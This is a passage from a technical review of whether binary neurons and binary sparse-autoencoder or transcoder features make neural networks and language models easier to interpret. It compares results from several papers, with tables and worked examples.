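| Dataset | BGN: error | BGN: widest layer, hidden layers | Best alternative: error | Best alternative: widest layer, hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
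| Diabetes | 3,756 | 6, 1 | 8,811 | 500, 2 |
| House prices | 0.32 | 158, 1 | 2.09 | 1,000, 1 |
| Parking | 6,955 | 1,000, 1 | 11,684 | 1,000, 3 |
| Chickenpox cases | 223.8 | 3, 1 | 214.3 | 500, 3 |
| Istanbul stock exchange | 2.27 | 5, 1 | 1.94 | 1,000, 1 |
| Power plant output | 17.18 | 187, 2 | 16.66 | 1,000, 2 |
| Bicycle hire | 3,574 | 259, 2 | 1,712 | 1,000, 2 |

BGN did better on three datasets and worse on four, including bicycle hire, where its error was about twice as high. It had a large lead on house prices mostly because the alternatives did badly. Even a three-level decision tree had an error of only 0.64 on that dataset. Leblanc and Germain suspect that nobody had tested the alternatives on this kind of data before.

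Three of the BGN networks have six neurons or fewer, so a person could plausibly read them in full. Doing this for the networks with 158 to 1,000 neurons per layer is unrealistic, even though each neuron uses at most two inputs.

Shrinking a large network after training worked less well. On the stock exchange and power plant data, Leblanc and Germain took the best alternative network and repeatedly removed half of its remaining weights, retraining it each time. Once it had as few weights as the BGN network, its error was much higher than the BGN network's.

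### A house-price network as five rules

To get a network that people could read, Leblanc and Germain stopped BGN on the housing data once it matched the three-level decision tree. The result has five hidden neurons and uses three of the eight available inputs. It predicts the price of a house in a given block by starting at $100,000 and adding:

- $127,000 if the block's median household income is above $65,460;
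- $101,000 if the median income in thousands of dollars, plus 0.59 times the median age of the houses, is above 63.56;
- $60,000 if the median income is above $28,200;
- $36,000 if the block has more than 622 bedrooms;
- $27,000 if the median age of the houses is above 20 years.

For a block with a median income of $50,000, a median house age of 30 years and 700 bedrooms, every rule except the $127,000 one applies, and the prediction is $324,000. If the income drops to $45,000, the combined income-and-age score drops from 67.7 to 62.7, so the $101,000 rule no longer applies and the prediction falls to $223,000. Readers can check these predictions with simple addition and use the rules to see what would have to change to get a different one.

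The rules overlap. An income above $65,460 also satisfies the other two income rules, so the three together add $288,000, not just $127,000. The rules describe the network's predictions, not the causes of house prices, so building more bedrooms might not raise prices. In the published description of the $101,000 rule, the equation combines income with house age, but the text says bedrooms.

Leblanc and Germain also compared slightly larger networks with deeper trees:

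| Neurons in the network | Network's error | Levels in the tree | Tree's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.636 | 3 | 0.641 |
| 7 | 0.585 | 4 | 0.578 |
| 8 | 0.502 | 5 | 0.529 |

A five-level tree can have up to 32 end points, so the eight-neuron network is probably easier to understand as a whole. For a single prediction, the tree may be easier to follow, because it needs at most five comparisons while the network needs eight and some addition. Making a network small enough to read also reduces its accuracy. In the main comparison, the 158-neuron network had about half the error of the five-neuron one.

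SHAP values can show which parts of such a network matter most. With one hidden layer, the prediction is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so Leblanc and Germain can calculate SHAP values for each neuron separately and ignore the inputs it doesn't use. For 20 inputs, the usual calculation covers about a million sets of inputs, while a neuron with two inputs has only four. The calculation gives every connection between an input and a neuron a score, and the scores of an input's connections add up to its overall importance. In a separate calculation, they score the neurons themselves by treating their binary outputs as inputs to the output layer.

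The connection scores don't show whether an effect is positive or negative. If an input raises the prediction through one neuron and lowers it through another, it can look important even though the two effects cancel. This matters little in the housing network, where every rule adds to the price.

### Decision trees from on/off codes

Ordinary networks are usually too large to read neuron by neuron, but people might be able to understand them from a short description of their on/off codes. In *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) extracted a decision tree from each layer of fully connected ReLU networks, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

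They recorded the code that each of the 55,000 training images produced in a layer, and labelled each distinct code with its most common class. They then trained a decision tree on these labelled codes, using only the on/off states as inputs. To classify a new image, they ran it through the network up to that layer and applied the tree to the resulting code. The table gives averages for three MNIST networks with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

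| Hidden layer | Different codes | Splits in the tree | Tree's accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

From the fifth layer on, the trees were about as accurate as the networks, which scored around 98%. A tree needs at least nine splits to separate ten classes. The first layer's tree was very large and less accurate, because almost every image had its own code, as Davel and colleagues had found earlier.

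These figures measure how often the tree's predictions are correct, not how often they match the network's. Mouton and Davel describe the trees as approximations.

Leaving out rare codes made the middle layers' trees shorter, with a modest loss of accuracy. In the fifth layer, keeping only codes shared by at least 100 training images cut the codes from 900 to 62 and the splits from 14 to 9, while accuracy fell to 96.41%. Many of the extra branches dealt with unusual images. In a narrower network with 20 neurons per layer, four oddly written 5s had the same fifth-layer code as 3,221 images of a 3, so a tree could not separate them.

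Mouton and Davel illustrated each branch with the average of the training images that reach it. In the last hidden layer of one network, neuron 66 was on only for images of the digit 0, while several others were on for mixtures of digits.

A rule such as "if neuron 66 is on, the image is a 0" is easy to follow, but it leaves out how the network recognises a 0. The tree is short because the earlier layers have already done most of the processing needed to tell the digits apart. The average images show which digits turn the neuron on, but not which strokes or pixels it depends on.

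*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) also turns neurons in trained networks into yes-or-no conditions and combines them into logical rules for each class. It calls the conditions "soft switches" because they sometimes turn on for other classes too. The rules can therefore contain many conditions that matter little to the network's decision.

### Tracing last-layer bits back to pixels

*CRISP* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate set of logical clauses for each of the 256 neurons in a network's last hidden layer, to explain each neuron's binary output in terms of the input. A clause is a list of conditions that must all hold, for example that one pixel is brighter than a certain level and another is not. A Tsetlin machine learns the clauses from examples and uses some as evidence that the neuron is on and others as evidence that it is off.

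The main tests used a network with binary weights and activations. Chan and colleagues first gave its output layer only the signs of the last hidden layer's values. Accuracy did not change on any of the three datasets. The output layer takes the sign of its inputs anyway, so accuracy could not have changed, and the result is not evidence that other networks can do without magnitudes.

They then replaced the true bits with the bits the clauses predicted and passed these through the network's output layer. KMNIST in the table is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

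| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Bits predicted correctly | Accuracy with the predicted bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.98% | 84.31% | 84.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.83% | 85.10% | 78.41% |
| KMNIST | 96.93% | 73.71% | 58.80% |
| SVHN | 73.10% | 73.12% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.39% | 70.99% | – |

Predicting the bits from the pixels was clearly the weak step. An accuracy of 85% per bit means that about 38 of the 256 bits are wrong for a typical image. On KMNIST, about 67 are wrong. Always guessing each neuron's more common state would get roughly 61% to 74% of the bits right, depending on the dataset, and the SVHN result is close to that baseline.

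A separate experiment correctly predicted 87.52% of bits on SVHN by reducing each colour value to a single bit, which is on if the value is above its median in the training images. More detailed encodings did worse. Chan and colleagues do not say which network this experiment used. Their fully binary network scored 73.10% on SVHN, and another with binary weights and ReLU activations scored 95.01%. They did not pass the predicted SVHN bits through the output layer, so we don't know how much of the network's accuracy those bits would preserve. Each result comes from a single training run.

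The clauses are easier to inspect than a table of weights, but with 50 for each of the 256 neurons, there are 12,800 of them. Chan and colleagues summarised them by mapping their conditions back onto the image. For a handwritten 0, the conditions that require dark pixels covered the background and the hole in the middle, and for a T-shirt, the conditions that require bright pixels followed its outline. The maps pool all the neurons, so they show which parts of the image the clauses use, but not what any single neuron means.

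### Pictures of learned features

Another way to study a neuron is to make a picture of what it responds to. *Learning to Train a Binary Neural Network* (Bethge, Yang and colleagues, 2018) does this with DeepDream, which repeatedly changes an image to increase the output of a chosen part of the network. The pictures from a full-precision DenseNet, a design in which each layer also receives the outputs of many earlier layers, contained rough animal faces and objects. A binary ResNet-18 produced noisier shapes and patches of plain grey. A binary DenseNet produced more object-like shapes than the ResNet and no obvious grey patches.

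They also used VisualBackProp, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed to a prediction. The full-precision ResNet-18 highlighted the outline of a lighthouse and the head of a dog. The binary version highlighted only small relevant parts, along with less relevant ones such as the horizon behind the lighthouse.

This is weak evidence that features in binary networks can be harder to recognise. Bethge and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, and the binary networks were much less accurate than an ordinary one, which could itself explain the poorer pictures. The binary ResNet-18 classified 42.0% of ImageNet images correctly and the binary DenseNet 50.0%, compared with about 70% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

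DeepDream may also work better on ordinary networks because it relies on gradients. Bethge and colleagues trained their binary networks with a clipped STE, which passed gradients only for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. They attribute the grey patches to information lost through binarisation, but if DeepDream used the same STE, some patches might be grey because no gradient reached them.

A logic solver can generate images without gradients. *Network Inversion of Binarised Neural Nets* (2024) describes converting a binary network with 20 hidden neurons and about 75% accuracy into a logical formula. The solver produced 100 images that the network was guaranteed to classify as a 2, and several of them looked nothing like a 2. For another network, the solver proved that no input would give the answer 8. A person can immediately understand this serious fault without knowing what any of the hidden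 neurons mean.

### Tests with people

No study on arXiv, where most research in this field first appears, seems to have tested whether people understand networks with binary hidden units better than comparable networks with continuous ones. Such a study may exist elsewhere, for example in human–computer interaction research.

The closest evidence is an experiment in *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which had 465 participants and used ordinary image networks. For each image, the method finds a small set of last-layer features whose contributions are enough to reproduce the network's prediction. It sets a threshold for each feature to turn it into a yes-or-no condition. It then blurs parts of the image until the condition switches off, and shows the viewer which parts were responsible.

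Participants saw images with explanations and the network's predictions, tried to work out the rule the network was using, and then predicted its answers for new images. This is a demanding test of understanding because an explanation that merely looks sensible doesn't help. Participants who saw explanations from ACE, an established method, scored 1.01 times the baseline group's score when telling huskies from wolves, and 0.96 times for otters and beavers. VisionLogic did better than ACE and another established method, CRAFT, in all three tasks, and the difference was statistically significant in two.

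The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the yes-or-no conditions. VisionLogic also selects features differently and checks which parts of the image they depend on, and either could explain why it helped. Its thresholds also vary by class, whereas a binary neuron uses the same threshold for every image. In ConvNeXt, one of the networks Geng and colleagues analysed, one feature appeared regularly in the explanations for 534 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the same output from that feature could count as "on" for one class and "off" for another.

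## Are binary features in language models easier to interpret than continuous ones?

Binary features usually score better on interpretability than continuous ones when every feature has equal weight. But in the small language model with the most thorough comparison, the advantage disappears when features are weighted by how often they fire. An auxiliary network extracts these features from the model's activations. They are different from the model's own neurons, most of which respond to several unrelated things.

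### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The usual auxiliary network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Its encoder calculates a strength for each feature. Its decoder has one vector per feature, multiplies each active feature's vector by its strength, and adds up the results. Training brings this sum as close as possible to the original activations. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, use the formula

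x̂ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec,

where x is the list of activations, x̂ its reconstruction, W_enc and W_dec the weights of the encoder and decoder, and b_enc and b_dec their biases. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, strengths of 0.2, 3.1, 1.4 and 0.9 become 0, 3.1, 1.4 and 0.

A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes the input of a component, such as a feed-forward block, and predicts that component's output. A skip-transcoder adds a direct linear path, W_skip x, from the input to the prediction, so the features only have to predict the part of the output that the linear path can't.

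To measure how much the features miss, researchers replace the language model's real activations with the reconstruction and check how much worse the model predicts the next token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

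### Why weak activations are a problem

A feature can mean one thing when it activates strongly and another when it activates weakly. Quirke and colleagues give an example from a continuous skip-transcoder. In the top 70% of its range of activation strengths, the feature fires inside the documentation text of Python code. In the bottom 30%, it also fires in many contexts unrelated to code. Anyone who looked only at the strongest examples would call it a code feature and be wrong about many of the tokens that activate it.

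TopK already removes some weak activations, and Gao and colleagues found that this made features more consistent. But the k activations it keeps can still differ greatly in strength, and later layers may use those differences.

The binary version removes them by setting every surviving activation to 1:

x̂ = W_dec Binarise[TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)] + b_dec.

The strengths 0, 3.1, 1.4 and 0 become 0, 1, 1 and 0, so both active features contribute their full vectors. The reconstruction depends only on which features are active. With 100,000 features and k = 32, there are about 2⁴¹⁴ possible sets of active features, so the binary code can still carry a lot of information.

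Quirke and colleagues trained the binary networks with a straight-through estimator based on the sigmoid function. They also tried a variant called GroupMax, which divides the features into k groups and switches on the largest in each.

### How a language model scored the features

The main experiments used SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, and compared several values of k with three training runs each. Quirke and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of four layers. Llama 3.1, another language model, wrote an explanation of each feature based on 40 text passages that activated it. It then used the explanation to judge whether new passages activated the feature. Of these passages, 50 did and 50 were chosen at random from those that did not.

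There were two versions of the test. In "detection", the judge decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In "fuzzing", it decides whether a highlighted token activates the feature. The score for both is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of active examples the judge identifies, FP the number of inactive examples it wrongly accepts, and FN the number of active examples it misses. If it identifies 40 of the 50 active passages and wrongly accepts 10 of the others, F1 is 0.8. Answering "active" every time would score 0.67, so a score near that level is poor.

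An explanation can also score highly and be wrong. One binary feature had perfect scores for an explanation based on the word "search" and its variants, yet Quirke and colleagues found several uses of such words that did not activate it. Random passages rarely contain these exceptions. Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes the task easier than it would be on real text. A judge that recognises 80% of active passages and wrongly accepts 10% of inactive ones has an F1 of 0.84 on a balanced test, but only about 0.14 if the feature is active in 1% of passages.

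### Plain and weighted averages

The binary skip-transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones on the unweighted average fuzzing score in every layer and at every k. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fires, the continuous features scored slightly better overall. The binary skip-transcoders also reconstructed activations less accurately and raised the language model's loss more.

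The difference comes from a few very active features. In layer 9, one binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. The binary features that fired most often tended to have low scores, and the examples for one of them showed no recognisable pattern.

Weighting features by how often they fire can change their average score substantially. Suppose a binary transcoder has 10,000 features with k = 32, and 20 of them fire on half of all tokens. Those 20 supply 10 of the 32 active features on an average token. If they score 0.5 and the rest score 0.9, the plain average is 0.90 and the weighted average is 0.78. The weighted average better reflects the features a person would meet when trying to explain a particular prediction, since the plain average describes a feature picked at random from the dictionary.

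An ablation experiment supports using the weighted average. Quirke and colleagues ordered the features of a binary transcoder by score, divided them into groups that fired about equally often in total, and switched off one group at a time. All but two groups, both with very high scores, had nearly the same effect on the language model's loss. Features that nobody can explain therefore matter about as much per firing as most explainable ones.

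However, weighted averages are noisy. In the made-up case, a random sample of 100 features would usually contain none of the 20 frequent ones and give a weighted score of 0.90, but a sample that included one would give about 0.62. Repeating the measurement over several layers and training runs reduces the noise but may not remove it.

The larger model gave a different result. These are the F1 scores for skip-transcoders on SmolLM2-1.7B with k = 32:

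| Test | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

In the larger model, the binary features still scored higher after weighting. But there was only one training run of each kind, and three of the four continuous scores are about what the judge would get by always answering "active", so the continuous transcoder may have been a poor one. Still, the advantage disappeared only in the smaller model, and it may not disappear at every size.

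### Does binarising move polysemanticity elsewhere?

Quirke and colleagues suspect that binarising moves the information in weak activations into the frequently active, uninterpretable features. They infer that it may be impossible to remove polysemanticity completely from neural activations, though they say they cannot prove this.

The pattern fits this account, but the experiments did not test it directly, so several other explanations remain possible. One could test it directly by checking whether the frequent binary features predict the weak activations of a continuous transcoder trained on the same layer.

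One is that the binary networks trained badly. Binary SAEs collapsed almost completely with Adam, the optimiser used for most of the smaller networks, so Quirke and colleagues switched to another. Some networks also had many dead features, which never fire. Dead features make the others fire more often, because TopK still selects k features for each input. With k = 32, the average firing rate is 0.1% if 32,000 features are alive and 1% if only 3,200 are. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures. A different initialisation and an extra loss term reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE.

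Another possibility is that the model does contain signals that matter on most tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied continuous SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B and found features that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They removed these features' directions from the activations of one layer and trained a new SAE on what remained, which produced almost no frequent features. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer features did not have this effect, and longer training did not eliminate the frequent features.

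Many of the frequent features came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so each pair represented the positive and negative halves of one continuous quantity. Sun and colleagues linked some of them to the token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others to the model's uncertainty about the next token. A binary feature that is on for the second half of every paragraph would fire on about half of all tokens and have a clear meaning, but short excerpts might not reveal that meaning. Some of the "uninterpretable" binary features could be like this.

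A binary SAE could also represent a continuous quantity with several features that have different thresholds, as BiTE does with the bits of one neuron. The feature with the lowest threshold may then fire very often. This explanation resembles Quirke and colleagues' in that information about strength moves into other features, but those features need not be polysemantic.

### Penalising frequent features

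Training can also discourage frequent features directly. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder with binary features and no TopK, and adds a penalty of −p log₂ p for each feature, where p is the feature's firing rate in a batch of examples. The penalty is 0.5 for a feature that fires half the time and 0.07 for one that fires 1% of the time. A second penalty discourages features from firing together.

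They report that the method avoids frequent features, but this may be partly due to how they count activity. They rank features on each example by "burstiness", log₂|h − p|, where h is the feature's bit and p is how often the feature is on. A feature with p = 0.5 scores −1 whether it is on or off, while one with p = 0.01 scores about −0.01 when it is on. The rare feature ranks much higher, so a count based on these rankings would tend to miss a feature that is on half the time.

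The next table compares the method with a continuous TopK SAE on two Llama 3.2 models. The score is the share of new examples for which a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, accepted the feature's explanation. A feature counts as interpretable if its score is above zero, which is a low standard.

| Model and layer | Interpretable features: TopK | Interpretable features: binary | Average score: TopK | Average score: binary |
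|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 2,614 | 2,249 | 0.439 | 0.422 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 2,389 | 3,370 | 0.450 | 0.370 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 2,540 | 3,882 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 1,900 | 3,963 | 0.389 | 0.324 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 2,286 | 5,956 | 0.402 | 0.308 |

The binary method found more interpretable features in four of the five cases, but its average score was lower in all five. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to put into words, and report that the binary method does better if they leave out some low-scoring features. The test uses only examples that activate the feature, so it doesn't penalize explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues had warned about this weakness in earlier scoring methods. For example, if a feature fires only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "the word *stop*" can score well.

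Cho and colleagues also combined groups of bits into numbers before decoding, while still training the encoder to produce bits. Using two bits per feature instead of one cut the reconstruction error by 30% and raised the average score from 0.360 to 0.371. The score was 0.391 with three bits and 0.376 with four. The number of interpretable features fell from 3,882 to 2,029, perhaps because features that each represented part of a continuous quantity merged into one. These scores don't suggest that a feature must have only two values to be interpretable.

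### Do binary features carry useful information?

Sparse probing tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a concept from a few features. Quirke and colleagues ran this test on SmolLM2-135M. They included versions they had fine-tuned so that inserting the transcoder changed the language model's predictions less. Higher scores are better, and each score is an average over three training runs.

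| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary with GroupMax | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

In the paper's table, binary transcoders did better than continuous ones in the same three of the four layers before and after fine-tuning. In layer 0, they were about five points behind both times. These results don't support the claim in the paper's text that binary transcoders did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards.

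Whatever the reason for the mismatch, the binarised features still carried information about these concepts, and binarising may have made that information easier for a simple classifier to use. The table doesn't show whether people find the features easier to interpret.

### Codebook features

An SAE describes a model that continues to run on its original activations. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put the discrete features inside the model. At selected components, they replaced the output vector with the unweighted sum of the k closest vectors in direction, or "codes", from a learned codebook. They then fine-tuned the whole model so that the other components could adapt. Later layers receive only the sum of the codes from each replaced component, whereas an SAE's reconstruction error may contain information the original model uses.

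Their clearest test used a small transformer that predicts sequences of two-digit numbers. Each of the 100 possible numbers, or states, can be followed by only ten others. The table shows how often the model's output followed these rules.

| Where the codebooks are | Active codes (k) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.77% |
| Attention only | 1 | 96.39% |
| Attention and feed-forward blocks | 1 | 63.65% |
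| Attention and feed-forward blocks | 4 | 76.32% |
| Attention and feed-forward blocks | 16 | 91.53% |
| Attention and feed-forward blocks | 128 | 95.82% |

Tamkin and colleagues examined the version in the third row. Many of its codes corresponded to a single state, and when one of these codes was on, the state was the right one 97.1% of the time. For the best neurons, the figure was 70.5% with thresholds set to catch the same share of cases. Replacing the codes in the feed-forward blocks with those for another state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the new state, so the codes also controlled the output.

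The version with these clear codes was also the least accurate in the table. Each codebook held 10,000 codes, while a feed-forward layer had 128 neurons. A continuous SAE with 10,000 features would be a better comparison because it would show how much of the improvement comes from discreteness and how much from having more features.

In a language model with 410 million parameters, codebooks with k = 8 on the attention heads lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The feed-forward blocks in the model with codebooks still produced continuous outputs.

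Tamkin and colleagues also used codes to change the topic of generated text. Without intervention, 7.5% of the texts mentioned football. Switching on one football code in each relevant attention head raised this to 47.5%, and replacing all eight active codes with copies of a football code raised it to 95%. Eight copies are equivalent to one code at eight times its normal strength, so the largest effect depended on a strength that a code cannot normally have.

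### Binarising weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a way to test whether activation magnitudes matter in a model that researchers can already partly interpret. A team at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with a loss of 0.15. A circuit's nodes include neurons and the channels through which attention heads exchange information.

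They inserted a step function at every node, which output one of two levels specific to that node rather than 0 or 1. To find starting levels, they tried thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the node's observed range. For each threshold, they averaged the activations below it and those above it, and they kept the pair of averages that harmed performance least. If a node's activations are 0, 0.2, 3.6 and 4, the levels are 0.1 and 3.8, and the step switches halfway between them, at 1.95. Each function began as the identity and gradually sharpened into a step.

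After binarisation, the circuits could often still do their tasks, but the results were very noisy. Among models with the same number of non-zero weights, those with more total parameters tended to have lower task loss after binarisation. Allowing more non-zero weights also tended to reduce the loss, but it made the circuits larger. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a small circuit that depends on activation magnitudes and a larger one that works with binary activations.

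A single bit could not replace some nodes, such as the three-valued bracket counter described earlier. One channel marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages these marks over the preceding text. This average is not binary, and it is higher inside a nested list than inside a simple one. Another attention head applies a threshold to it, which determines whether the model closes one bracket or two.

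The node's magnitude also explains a mistake by the model that could not be explained by describing the node as "on" or "off". If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one bracket in 10. A long nested list can therefore look like a short simple one. The team used this to predict that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

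The values of other nodes grow steadily through the text so that attention favours recent tokens. One bit could separate early tokens from late ones but could not show the order of the late ones.

### Low-precision weights and shared neurons

Lowering the precision of the weights instead of the activations doesn't seem to give each feature its own neuron either. In toy experiments, small networks compressed 20 input features into five neurons and then reconstructed them. When the features were rarely active, both ordinary networks and networks with low-precision weights used the same neurons to represent several features.

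With low-precision weights, features had to be slightly rarer before this sharing began. Over a narrow range, the sharing was also tidier, with pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. With 400 features and 30 neurons, the two kinds of network behaved almost identically. The experiments were brief and informal, so these small differences may not hold in larger models.
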